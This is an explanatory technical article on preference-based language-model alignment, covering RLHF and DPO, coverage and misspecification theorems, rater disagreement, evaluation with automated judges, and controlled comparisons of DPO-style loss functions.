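# What changing the loss function can and cannot fix in preference-based alignment

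## How preference training works and what counts as a cheap change

Preference-based alignment methods adjust a language model's behaviour using comparisons between answers. A person or a program marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then shifts the model towards answers like the marked one. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers apply it once a model can already write, to make the model more helpful or more careful. The result often disappoints in some respect, and the developer must then decide whether to change the loss function, which is the formula that training minimises, or to pay for a more expensive change.

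### From examples to comparisons

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer, so we can treat the model as a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt, which researchers call the policy.

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a model that continues documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns it into one that answers requests. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more likely. Somebody has to write the answers, though, and recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. In the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert gives this as a core reason why comparisons between answers work so well.

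Comparison data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Both answers may be wrong, and the chosen one may only be clearer or less wrong than the rejected one. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a binary label before training.

To learn from such verdicts one needs a model of how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer y a numerical score, the reward r(y), and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at

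P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only differences count: adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves every probability as it was.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

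Classic RLHF puts these pieces together in two stages after SFT. Developers first train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. For each pair the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows. They then let the policy write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy to maximise

average r(y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

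The reference is a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference's, and beta (β) sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones it was fitted on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

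The reinforcement learning stage is awkward to run. The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs an extra network to estimate expected reward (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The policy also has to generate text throughout training.

### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the generation. Rafailov and colleagues began from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. Take one prompt, and write π(y) for the policy's probability of answer y and ref(y) for the reference model's. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

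average of [log(π(y)/ref(y)) − r(y)/β]

where the average runs over answers drawn from π. Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model according to reward:

π_opt(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise then equals KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are the same, so π_opt is the best policy.

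Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible text. The trick is to solve the formula for the reward instead:

r(y) = β · log(π_opt(y)/ref(y)) + β · log Z

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β · log Z is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy π in the place of π_opt gives the DPO loss for one pair:

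loss = −log σ(β · log(π(chosen)/ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected)/ref(rejected)))

The two terms inside σ are implicit rewards, and their difference is the margin. The full loss is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers are both 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose that after some training, with beta at 0.1, the chosen answer's log-ratio is +2 and the rejected answer's is −3. The chosen answer is now about seven times more likely than under the reference model, and the rejected one about twenty times less likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is about 0.474. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, because they also differ by 5.

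The gradient (the direction and size of each training step) raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with strength β · σ(−margin). For the worked pair, σ(−margin) has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38, so pairs the model already ranks correctly have less effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Beta also sets how far the policy must move from the reference model to reach a given margin. A margin of 0.5 requires a gap of 5 between the log-ratios when beta is 0.1, and a gap of 50 when beta is 0.01. A small beta therefore both allows and requires larger departures from the reference model.

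As Rafailov and colleagues describe it, DPO starts with on-policy data. The reference model writes both answers, people label them, and training starts from that same model. But they also expected that developers would rather reuse public datasets, whose answers come from other models.

In *Lecture 6* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert says that DPO can now produce a solid model but not the best one. Recent open recipes still include it, such as the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, but most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. The evidence about DPO is therefore mostly about open models of modest size.

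### Four places to intervene

Preference training goes wrong in several recurring ways. Preferred answers can become less likely while the loss falls (likelihood displacement). Models become long-winded and learn random errors in the labels. After a certain point, real quality drops even though the objective still improves (over-optimisation). Models also behave badly on kinds of answer that the dataset never contained, and they sacrifice accuracy to flatter users or agree with them (sycophancy).

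A developer facing one of these problems can change the loss, the stored data, how new answers are sampled, or how answers are judged.

Changing **the loss** means changing the objective, the weights on individual pairs, or settings such as beta and the learning rate, while keeping every prompt, answer and label the same. The cost is computing time. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) swept DPO settings for a 32-billion-parameter model in about 18 hours, using 64 GPUs per job. At the $2 per GPU-hour they assume, a job that ran for all 18 hours would cost about $2,300.

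Even a change as simple as retuning two hyperparameters can have a large effect. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied only the learning rate and beta. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations ended about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its starting point. The good settings did not carry over reliably to other model sizes or datasets. Anyone who claims that a new loss or dataset helps therefore has to show that the gain is more than the effect of a better-tuned learning rate.

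A developer can also change **the stored data** by adding pairs, swapping in other answers, or collecting a different dataset. A public dataset costs nothing, but Lambert puts a small contract for human comparisons at about $500,000, typically delivered over about six weeks, and warns that buyers discard much of the early data.

Sampling new answers from the model during training adds a generation step that DPO on stored pairs avoids. As a rough guide to the scale, Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage took about five days. The team later ran it for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which cost about $226,000 at the same price. That run used long reasoning traces and aimed for the highest possible score, so a few rounds of new answers for ordinary chat would cost far less.

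**Judging** covers who or what decides which answer is better. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that one comparison costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and under a cent from a model. Labeling a dataset the size of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, which has 170,000 dialogues, would therefore cost at least $170,000 with human judges and less than $1,700 with a model. Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent but systematically biased. Sampling new answers also requires judging, because those answers have no labels yet. If an experiment samples new answers and also uses a stronger judge, its result cannot be attributed to either change alone.

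Liu and colleagues classify DPO research differently, by data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property. Their data category includes methods that only rewrite the objective, such as one that minimises the loss of the worst-off group of annotators. This is a sensible way to organise the literature by topic, but it does not separate changes that take an afternoon from those that require paying for a contract.

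### Border cases

Some changes seem to belong at two levels, and the most common is filtering out preference pairs. The DPO loss is an average over pairs, so deleting a pair has the same effect as giving it zero weight, apart from rescaling the average. Mathematically, filtering is therefore a loss-level change.

Weighting the preference pairs differently is only a change to the loss if the weights are computed from the existing dataset. A rule such as "drop pairs whose chosen answer is more than twice as long as the rejected one" meets this condition, since it gives those pairs a weight of zero using only the stored answers. If a developer instead asks a stronger model to check every label and drops the pairs on which it disagrees, the weights add information that the original dataset did not contain, and any improvement is at least partly due to the stronger model. The same distinction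 applies to losses that require the chosen answer to win by a specified amount. This is only a change to the loss if the amount comes from ratings stored with the pairs, but it also adds new information if the amount comes from a newly built judge.

Re-labelling old answers counts as a change in judging because it adds new feedback, even though the answers stay the same. One could write a flipped label as a minus sign in the loss, but somebody still has to find out which pairs to flip. *RLTHF (2025)* proposes a scheme in which a model labels the data, a reward model's scores are used to pick out the samples the first model probably got wrong, and people correct those. Picking out the samples uses existing labels, but correcting them requires new feedback.

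### How researchers score the result

The loss on held-out pairs, the validation loss, does not reliably show which model is better. When Mahadik and colleagues ranked settings by validation loss, the ranking barely correlated with results on downstream tests (0.10 to 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and for their smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat. This is partly because the loss depends on beta. The worked pair above, with the same two log-ratios, would have a loss of 0.668 at a beta of 0.01 and 0.079 at 0.5. But the correlation remained erratic when they compared only runs with the same beta.

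Most studies report a win rate instead. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test, the evaluated model and a baseline model answer the same 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 estimates the probability that the evaluated model's answer to each is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means parity. Rafailov and colleagues checked a similar judge against people on summaries of forum posts. GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of the judgments comparing DPO with PPO, and people agreed with one another on 65%. But the wording of GPT-4's prompt changed which method won. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when the prompt mentioned conciseness and 47% when it did not.

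The best-documented weakness of automated judges is that they favor longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a GPT-4 model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for this, the paper uses a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model answered, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. With this correction, the same model's win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking of models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, with the correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98.

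The corrected figure is still a judge's opinion, and the adjustment doesn't remove biases unrelated to length, such as a judge's preference for its own writing or for lists. The figure can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues could raise a win rate from 3.7% to 12.2% by cutting most of a model's answers down to a few characters, even with a safeguard in place.

A program can check the answer to a sum, or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, so measuring accuracy on such tasks requires no judge. These tests don't measure tone, tact or most of what people ask a chatbot for, and their results often disagree. Mahadik and colleagues found average correlations between −0.10 and 0.27 among seven fixed-answer benchmarks, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 among four chat tests. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the learning rate that did best on the fixed-answer tests was five times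 higher than the one that did best on the chat tests, so the better setting depended on the model's intended use. Leaked test questions can also distort scores. Ettinger and colleagues point to cases in which a model had already been trained on the evaluation data, and meaningless rewards then improved its scores as much as correct ones did.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof can establish that no loss will recover something the comparisons don't determine, provided its assumptions hold. Comparing several losses on the same pairs measures how much the choice of loss matters for a given model and dataset, if the experimenters tuned each one fairly. Experiments on a single failure can show that a specific change to the loss fixes it, but they seldom show what else the change does. Holding the loss fixed and varying the data measures how much better pairs help, and comparing stored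 with fresh answers under the same judge isolates the effect of sampling. Cases of faulty feedback can show that a model got worse by doing what its labels rewarded.

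## Proofs about what a fixed set of comparisons can determine

Training on stored preference pairs produces a policy from a dataset and a starting model. Suppose two different states of the world would produce the same labelled pairs with the same probabilities. Training then has the same input in both worlds, so any given loss leads to the same policy in both. If no single policy is good in both worlds, every loss fails in at least one of them.

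### One dataset, two worlds

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and a dataset compares only A with B. A wins 73% of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry model its reward is one point higher than B's. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, C could be an excellent answer worth 3 or a bad one worth −1. The labels would be the same either way, because nobody judged C.

Now let the trained policy give C with probability p and A the rest of the time.

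| | Best possible reward | Policy's average reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is worth 3 | 3 | 1 + 2p | 2 − 2p |
| C is worth −1 | 1 | 1 − 2p | 2p |

The shortfalls add up to 2, so one of them is always at least 1. Giving some probability to B increases both. Even a million more comparisons of A with B would not resolve the uncertainty, but a handful involving C would.

Without new comparisons, only an assumption can rule out one of the worlds. Suppose the three answers differ only in how much jargon they contain, B lies halfway between A and C, and each equal increase in jargon lowers the reward by the same amount. Then C's reward must be as far below B's as B's is below A's, which makes it −1. A pretrained model introduces assumptions of this kind whenever it treats an unseen answer as similar to a seen one.

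In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in a toy setting with 100 answers, each described by 16 numbers that determined its reward. They generated 10,000 preference pairs from 50 of the answers, which did not include the best one. DPO still raised the probability of the best answer, as did reinforcement learning with a reward model. They then removed the descriptions, so that knowing about one answer revealed nothing about another. DPO now shifted probability onto unseen answers regardless of their quality. Real language models lie somewhere between these extremes, and the proofs below mostly don't establish where.

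Unseen answers are the simplest example of what a fixed set of comparisons can leave undetermined. Raters can also produce the same labels whether flattery improves an answer or only fools them. Similarly, a 70% win rate can mean that two answers are close in quality, or that one is clearly better but the raters were careless. The labels can't distinguish these two explanations unless the raters' error rate is known from another source.

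### How much coverage training needs

In practice, a good answer is more often rare in the data than absent. Researchers measure this rarity with coverage coefficients, which compare how often a policy gives an answer with how often the data source does. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) treats some condition on coverage as unavoidable, because the stored answers come from one distribution and the guarantee must hold for another.

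Song and colleagues compared the coverage that classic RLHF needs with the coverage needed by DPO and its relative IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which uses a squared loss. They call classic RLHF online reinforcement learning because the policy generates new answers during training, but the reward model is trained on the same stored pairs that DPO uses, with no new human judgments.

Their strong condition, global coverage, requires a constant C such that

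π(y) / ref(y) ≤ C

for every answer y and every policy π that training could produce. If some of those policies always give a single answer, the reference model must give each such answer a probability of at least 1/C. The weaker condition, local coverage, requires the bound only for policies within a set KL divergence of the reference model.

A small example shows why DPO needs the strong condition. Suppose the reference model gives A half the time, B half the time and never C. Set β to 1, and let A again lead B by one point. A policy with probabilities of 73% for A, 27% for B and 0% for C has the right margin, and so does a policy with 7.3%, 2.7% and 90%. Both have the same DPO loss, because it depends only on the ratio between A and B. But the second policy usually gives C, which the reference model never gives, so its KL divergence is infinite and its score on the penalised objective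 is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove that such failures remain possible even if the implicit rewards of A and B are almost exactly right in absolute terms as well as relative to each other. They prove a similar result for IPO.

RLHF avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on answers that the policy generates. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R. The reference model has no KL penalty, so its penalized score is at least −R, while the trained policy's is at most R − β · KL. Training maximizes the penalized score, so the trained policy must do at least as well as the reference model, which means the KL divergence cannot exceed 2R/β. Local coverage is therefore enough to guarantee that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times the local coverage constant times the square root of the reward model's average squared error.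 For DPO, Song and colleagues prove a bound of the same form with the global coverage constant, which is never smaller than the local one and can be much larger.

These theorems are consistent with the two-worlds argument. They define the best policy as the one that maximises the penalised objective, and that policy never gives an answer to which the reference model assigns zero probability. This protects RLHF if C is bad, but it also means RLHF cannot detect that C is excellent.

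Real language models meet the global condition only with a very large constant. A language model assigns some positive probability to every text, so the constant is finite. But a 100-token answer whose tokens average a probability of 0.1 has a probability of about 10^−100, and a policy that settled on it would need a constant of 10^100. The local condition is easier to meet, but with scores between −5 and 5 and β at 0.1, the theorem allows a KL divergence of 100. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can still permit exponentially large ratios. Neither bound predicts how well a real model will do, but the analysis is useful because it shows that DPO fails to control what the policy writes away from the data.

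Song and colleagues tested that diagnosis with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on fresh answers from the policy. Generating these answers takes time, but they need no labels. On summaries of forum posts, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO, which the team takes as a sign that coverage may not fully explain RLHF's advantage.

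### What fresh labels add

Sampling new answers and also having someone judge them takes more work, but it adds information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with offline training in a simplified model where each answer has a fixed list of features and training adjusts only the weights on those features.

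They first prove a lower bound for every method that learns only from pairs sampled from the starting model, whatever its loss. In the worst case, getting within a distance ε of the target weights takes a number of pairs proportional to

C / ε²

where C now measures how well the starting model's answers cover the features that matter to the target policy. Their analysis of on-policy DPO alternates between sampling a batch from the current policy, labelling it, and training on it. The total number of pairs then grows roughly as the larger of

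R² / ε² and C · log(R/ε)

where R limits how far the target weights can lie from the starting ones. Coverage multiplies 1/ε² in the offline bound, but only a logarithm here. With C at 1,000, R at 7 and ε at 0.1, and with constants and minor logarithmic factors dropped, the formulas give 100,000 pairs offline and about 4,900 on-policy.

The gain comes from improving coverage. A first batch of about C pairs is enough to move the policy roughly towards the target. The new policy writes informative answers more often than the starting model, so a second batch of the same size provides more information. But the first batch has to come from the starting model, and if that model almost never writes an informative answer, on-policy training begins just as slowly as offline training.

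Several of the assumptions favour the on-policy method. The labels must follow the true preferences exactly, the policy class must contain the target, and each batch must be large enough. If a developer uses an AI judge, the policy will converge on the judge's preferences instead. Language model training also changes the features, so the speed-up is a reason to expect sampling to help, but it doesn't show by how much.

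The lower bound also doesn't rule out improvement from better stored data. If the pairs come from a different model, that model's coverage matters instead of the starting model's. Kim and colleagues construct a sampling distribution, computed before training, that covers every feature direction. Drawing half of each batch from it removes the dependence on C and gives convergence in two rounds. The construction requires solving an optimisation problem over the possible answers for every prompt, so it isn't practical for a language model.

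### A loss that needs less coverage

Some methods that use stored pairs don't need global coverage, as DPO does. *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (2024) offers an offline method with a weaker coverage requirement. The strongest result for a simple change of loss is in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024). Its method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes essentially one line of DPO.

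Write z for the ratio π(y)/ref(y). The DPO loss uses β · log z as the implicit reward of an answer. χPO uses

β · (z + log z)

and also clips the margin to a fixed range. The extra z corresponds to a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average of z over the policy's own answers. KL divergence grows only with the average of log z, so it is much more lenient towards an answer that has become thousands of times more likely.

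In the worked pair from the description of DPO, with β at 0.1, DPO needed log-ratios of +2 and −3 to reach a margin of 0.5. χPO reaches the same margin at about +1.1 and −1.2, so the chosen answer becomes three times more likely instead of seven. The difference is much greater for larger rewards. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 times more likely than the reference model does. Under the χPO penalty, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant factor.

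χPO's guarantee depends on the coverage of a single policy. The coverage C of a policy π is the average of π(y)/ref(y) over answers y drawn from π. For a policy that always gives one answer, C is one divided by that answer's probability under the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the comparison policy's coverage and n is the number of preference pairs. This bound holds however badly the data cover other policies. The corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

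The paper gives an example with four possible answers. The reference model gives a plain answer 50% of the time, a useless one 40%, and two others, X and Y, 5% each. The plain answer is worth 0.5, X is worth 1, and the useless answer and Y are worth 0. The learner considers only two possibilities, these values and the same values with X and Y swapped. If the dataset has ten pairs sampled from the reference model, there is a 12% chance that neither X nor Y appears. The labels then fit both possibilities equally well, and training may settle on the wrong one. If it does, the formulas for the two methods give the following policies.

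| Policy | Plain answer | Y (worthless) | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 62% | 17% | 0.33 |

Both methods start from the same wrong estimate, but χPO puts less probability on Y as a result. In this small case, a larger β repairs most of DPO's damage. Huang and colleagues prove that the difference between the methods grows as the dataset gets larger and X and Y get correspondingly rarer. χPO can then use a lower β and quickly approach the plain answer's reward. DPO needs a high β to avoid putting too much probability on Y, and this keeps it too close to the reference model.

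Their experiment is consistent with this. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise forum posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. At a standard setting (β of 0.05 and one pass through the data), χPO won 56.5% of comparisons with the baseline and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With β at 0.005 and two passes, χPO won 52.8% and DPO won 3.4%. So χPO mostly protected against bad settings, and a developer who had already tuned DPO would have gained little by switching.

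χPO doesn't escape the two-worlds argument, because it never discovers that X is the best answer. It promises only to do about as well as the policies that the data cover. The theorem also requires that the policy class contain the best policy under the new penalty, and that rewards be bounded. If rewards range over three points, the bound includes a factor of e^6, or about 400, so it is too loose to say how many pairs a real project needs. The best β depends on coverage, which the developer doesn't know.

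The guarantee fails altogether if preferences can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No reward function fits such preferences, so the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two cases in which such a policy exists and the data cover it well, but every algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 in one of them, however many pairs it receives. To confirm that no other policy beats a given one, an algorithm must know how that policy does against its rivals, and the data may not cover those rivals.

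### When the model cannot fit the preferences

The results so far assume that the policy class contains the right policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) drops that assumption. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so some reward functions have no matching policy in the class. The paper proves that DPO then picks the implicit reward closest to the true one, with closeness depending on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

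Their example has three answers, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number t. The answers' probabilities are proportional to

(e^t, e^−t, 1)

Training starts at t = 0, where each answer has probability one third and the average reward is 2. A negative t favours answer 2, the best one, while a positive t favours answer 1 at the expense of answer 2.

Each kind of comparison pulls t towards a different value:

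| Comparison | True lead | Implicit lead | Value of βt that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 over answer 3 | 1 | βt | 1 |
| Answer 2 over answer 1 | 1 | −2βt | −0.5 |
| Answer 2 over answer 3 | 2 | −βt | −2 |

No value of t fits all three comparisons. If comparisons of answers 1 and 3 dominate the dataset, DPO makes βt close to 1, so t is about 0.5 when β = 2. The probabilities become 51%, 19% and 31%, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.88, whereas t = −0.5 would have raised it to about 2.20. The reward falls even though every label follows the true rewards, the data is unlimited, and the optimiser finds the exact minimum of the loss.

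If the other two comparisons are equally common, the slope of the loss at t = 0 shows that DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction once comparisons of answers 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the data. Sampling both answers from the uniform starting model would make all three comparisons equally common, and DPO would then improve the policy. The example is therefore a concern for datasets assembled in some other way. Changing the loss to give less weight to overrepresented comparisons could be a simple fix, but in a real dataset most pairs of answers appear only once, so there are no useful counts for computing the weights.

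The reference model gives every answer a probability of one third, which satisfies global coverage with a constant of 3. Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is sufficient for DPO if DPO's implicit rewards are also accurate on the data. A policy with one adjustable number can't make them accurate here, so the proof doesn't apply. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would not have chosen a policy with a lower average reward than the starting policy, because it could always keep the starting policy.

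Gopalan and colleagues also propose a fix, AuxDPO, that keeps the stored pairs. It gives each stored answer an extra trainable number, δ, and adds the difference between the pair's two δ values to the DPO margin. Without restrictions, these numbers could fit all the labels and leave nothing for the policy to learn, so a second term in the loss pushes them towards patterns that would have no effect on the policy if they were part of the reward.

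In the three-answer example, a pattern that adds the same amount to answers 1 and 2 has no effect on t, because t only moves those answers in opposite directions. Let that amount be c, with nothing added to answer 3. Fitting the lead of answer 1 over answer 3 requires βt + c = 1, and fitting the lead of answer 2 over answer 3 requires −βt + c = 2. The solution, c = 1.5 and βt = −0.5, also fits the lead of answer 2 over answer 1. With β at 2, t is −0.25 and the average reward rises to about 2.09. The frequencies no longer matter as long as the data contain enough different comparisons to determine both unknowns. If the data compared only answers 1 and 3, many combinations of c and βt would fit, and the problem would again be missing information.

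The general theorem holds when β is large enough to keep the policy so close to the reference model that linear approximations are accurate. Developers commonly use β values of 0.1 or less, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary practice.

The test results are nevertheless encouraging. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chat comparisons labelled by AI, and tested it on MMLU-Pro exam questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. When training and test questions both came from MMLU-Pro, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The team also measured how often three models ranked a correct or preferred answer above a worse one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve comparisons, though IPO did better than AuxDPO in one. These tests don't measure the quality of open-ended chat, and the team reported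 no margins of error for the accuracies. But they show that changing the loss can help a model learn more from the same pairs, at least when the pairs contain the missing information.

### Raters who disagree

A single reward function can also fail because different people want different things. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A by one point and 30% prefer answer B by five points. A wins 51.4% of the time in their pooled labels. A would also win 51.4% of the time if every rater preferred it by 0.055 points. Averaged over raters, B is 0.8 points better in the first case, while A is 0.055 points better in the second. If the dataset doesn't record who gave each label, the two cases can't be told apart.

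Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove this in general in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. With at least two answers and two types of rater, no method can learn from anonymous labels which answer has the highest average reward. Using the average is partly an ethical choice, but they also show that comparisons can't support some popular alternatives, such as maximising the reward of the worst-off group. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes none of that group's choices, but it can change which group is worst off. The rule therefore has no definite answer unless somebody supplies a common scale for the groups' rewards.

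With pooled labels, DPO ranks each answer by its chance of beating a random alternative from the dataset, which social choice theorists call the Borda count. Shirali and colleagues imagine one group that loves long summaries, one that loves short ones, and one that slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but medium ones beat either of them in 50.3% of comparisons, so DPO favours medium. Medium wins despite its lower average reward because a vote records which answer won but not by how much.

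The ranking also depends on the mix of alternatives in the data. In another of their examples, doubling a third answer's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. To see how common this might be, they estimated group preferences for 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and its top choice for 136. The same mechanism applies to chatbot answers, since it requires only that raters differ and that one score has to fit them all. The percentages may not carry over, because they come from survey questions with a few fixed options and respondents grouped by political leaning.

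Knowing which labels came from the same person recovers some of the information lost by pooling. In the divided population above, a rater who judged the same pair twice, with independent random errors, would choose A both times in 37.4% of cases, compared with 26.4% in the uniform population. A model can also learn these patterns from different comparisons labelled by the same person, so raters don't have to judge the same pair twice. Shirali and colleagues use these patterns to estimate how much raters disagree about each pair and add a correction to the DPO loss. The correction is approximate, but it requires no names or demographic details.

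An exact solution is possible if every pair has a label from each type of rater and each type follows Bradley-Terry. The probability that everyone prefers A, divided by the probability that everyone prefers B, equals e raised to the sum, across types, of A's reward minus B's. Training only on unanimous pairs, with the DPO margin multiplied by the number of types, therefore recovers the policy with the best average reward. However, this discards every pair on which the types disagree. With ten types, each equally likely to prefer either response, only about 0.2% of pairs would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss of this direct form can use the disagreements and still be guaranteed to reach the right policy with enough data.

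In a test on Llama 3 8B with three artificial rater types that preferred different lengths, the policy trained with the unanimous loss ranked responses in agreement with the true average reward in 71.7% of cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. But labels for each pair were redrawn until all three types agreed, so the result doesn't reflect the effect of discarding data. A less wasteful option is to train a reward model for each type, average the scores, relabel the pairs and run ordinary DPO. If the dataset already includes reliable rater types, this requires no new human labels, only more training and storage.

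A developer could also give different users different answers instead of seeking one policy for everyone. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies this for known users who share a set of answer features but weight them differently. He proves that a simple learning method works efficiently exactly when the users are diverse enough that their weights together cover every feature direction that could change somebody's best answer. If no rater cares about formality, for example, the model learns little from the labels about how to represent it. In online training, the total reward lost to mistakes stays bounded if the condition holds and otherwise grows with the logarithm of the number of interactions. The theorem also assumes that each user's best answer beats every other by some minimum margin, which is doubtful for language models unless near-identical wordings count as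 the same answer.

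## Controlled comparisons of loss functions on the same data

The proofs do not rule out a loss that gets better results from the same pairs, and researchers have proposed dozens of candidates since DPO appeared. Most beat DPO in the experiments published with them. But those experiments used different models, datasets and tests, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. A fairer comparison trains the same model on the same pairs with each loss.

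### How the variants differ

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, analyzed more than ten of these losses and found that they recombine a small set of components. Write s(y) for an answer's log-ratio, log(π(y)/ref(y)). The DPO loss is −log σ(β · [s(chosen) − s(rejected)]), which keeps falling as s(chosen) − s(rejected) grows, but more and more slowly.

IPO changes the shape of the loss. It squares the distance from a target:

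(s(chosen) − s(rejected) − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5, the same as in the worked pair from the description of DPO, where the log-ratios were +2 and −3. IPO would leave that pair unchanged and would narrow the gap if it grew past 5, whereas DPO would keep widening it. SLiC-HF, which Liu and colleagues list as a contemporary of DPO, uses a hinge loss that falls to zero at a set gap and stays at zero for larger gaps.

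SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) removes the reference model and corrects for length. Let a(y) be log π(y) divided by the number of tokens in y. The loss is

−log σ(β · a(chosen) − β · a(rejected) − γ)

where γ is a margin by which the chosen answer should win. DPO adds up log-ratios over all the tokens, so long answers can build up large scores, while SimPO uses the average per token. Averages are much smaller numbers than sums, so SimPO usually needs a much larger β. Zhao and colleagues point out that the margin does some of the work of the missing reference model: the loss is the same as if there were an imaginary reference that favoured every chosen answer by a fixed amount.

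ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) also averages over tokens. With p(y) = exp(a(y)), its loss is

−log p(chosen) − λ · log σ(log[p(chosen)/(1 − p(chosen))] − log[p(rejected)/(1 − p(rejected))])

The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer, so ORPO can do SFT and preference training in one stage. λ sets the weight of the comparison term.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) never compares the two answers directly:

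−λ₁ · σ(β · s(chosen) − z) − λ₂ · σ(z − β · s(rejected))

Here z is β times the policy's average KL divergence from the reference, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Each term contains only one answer, so KTO also works on single answers marked good or bad.

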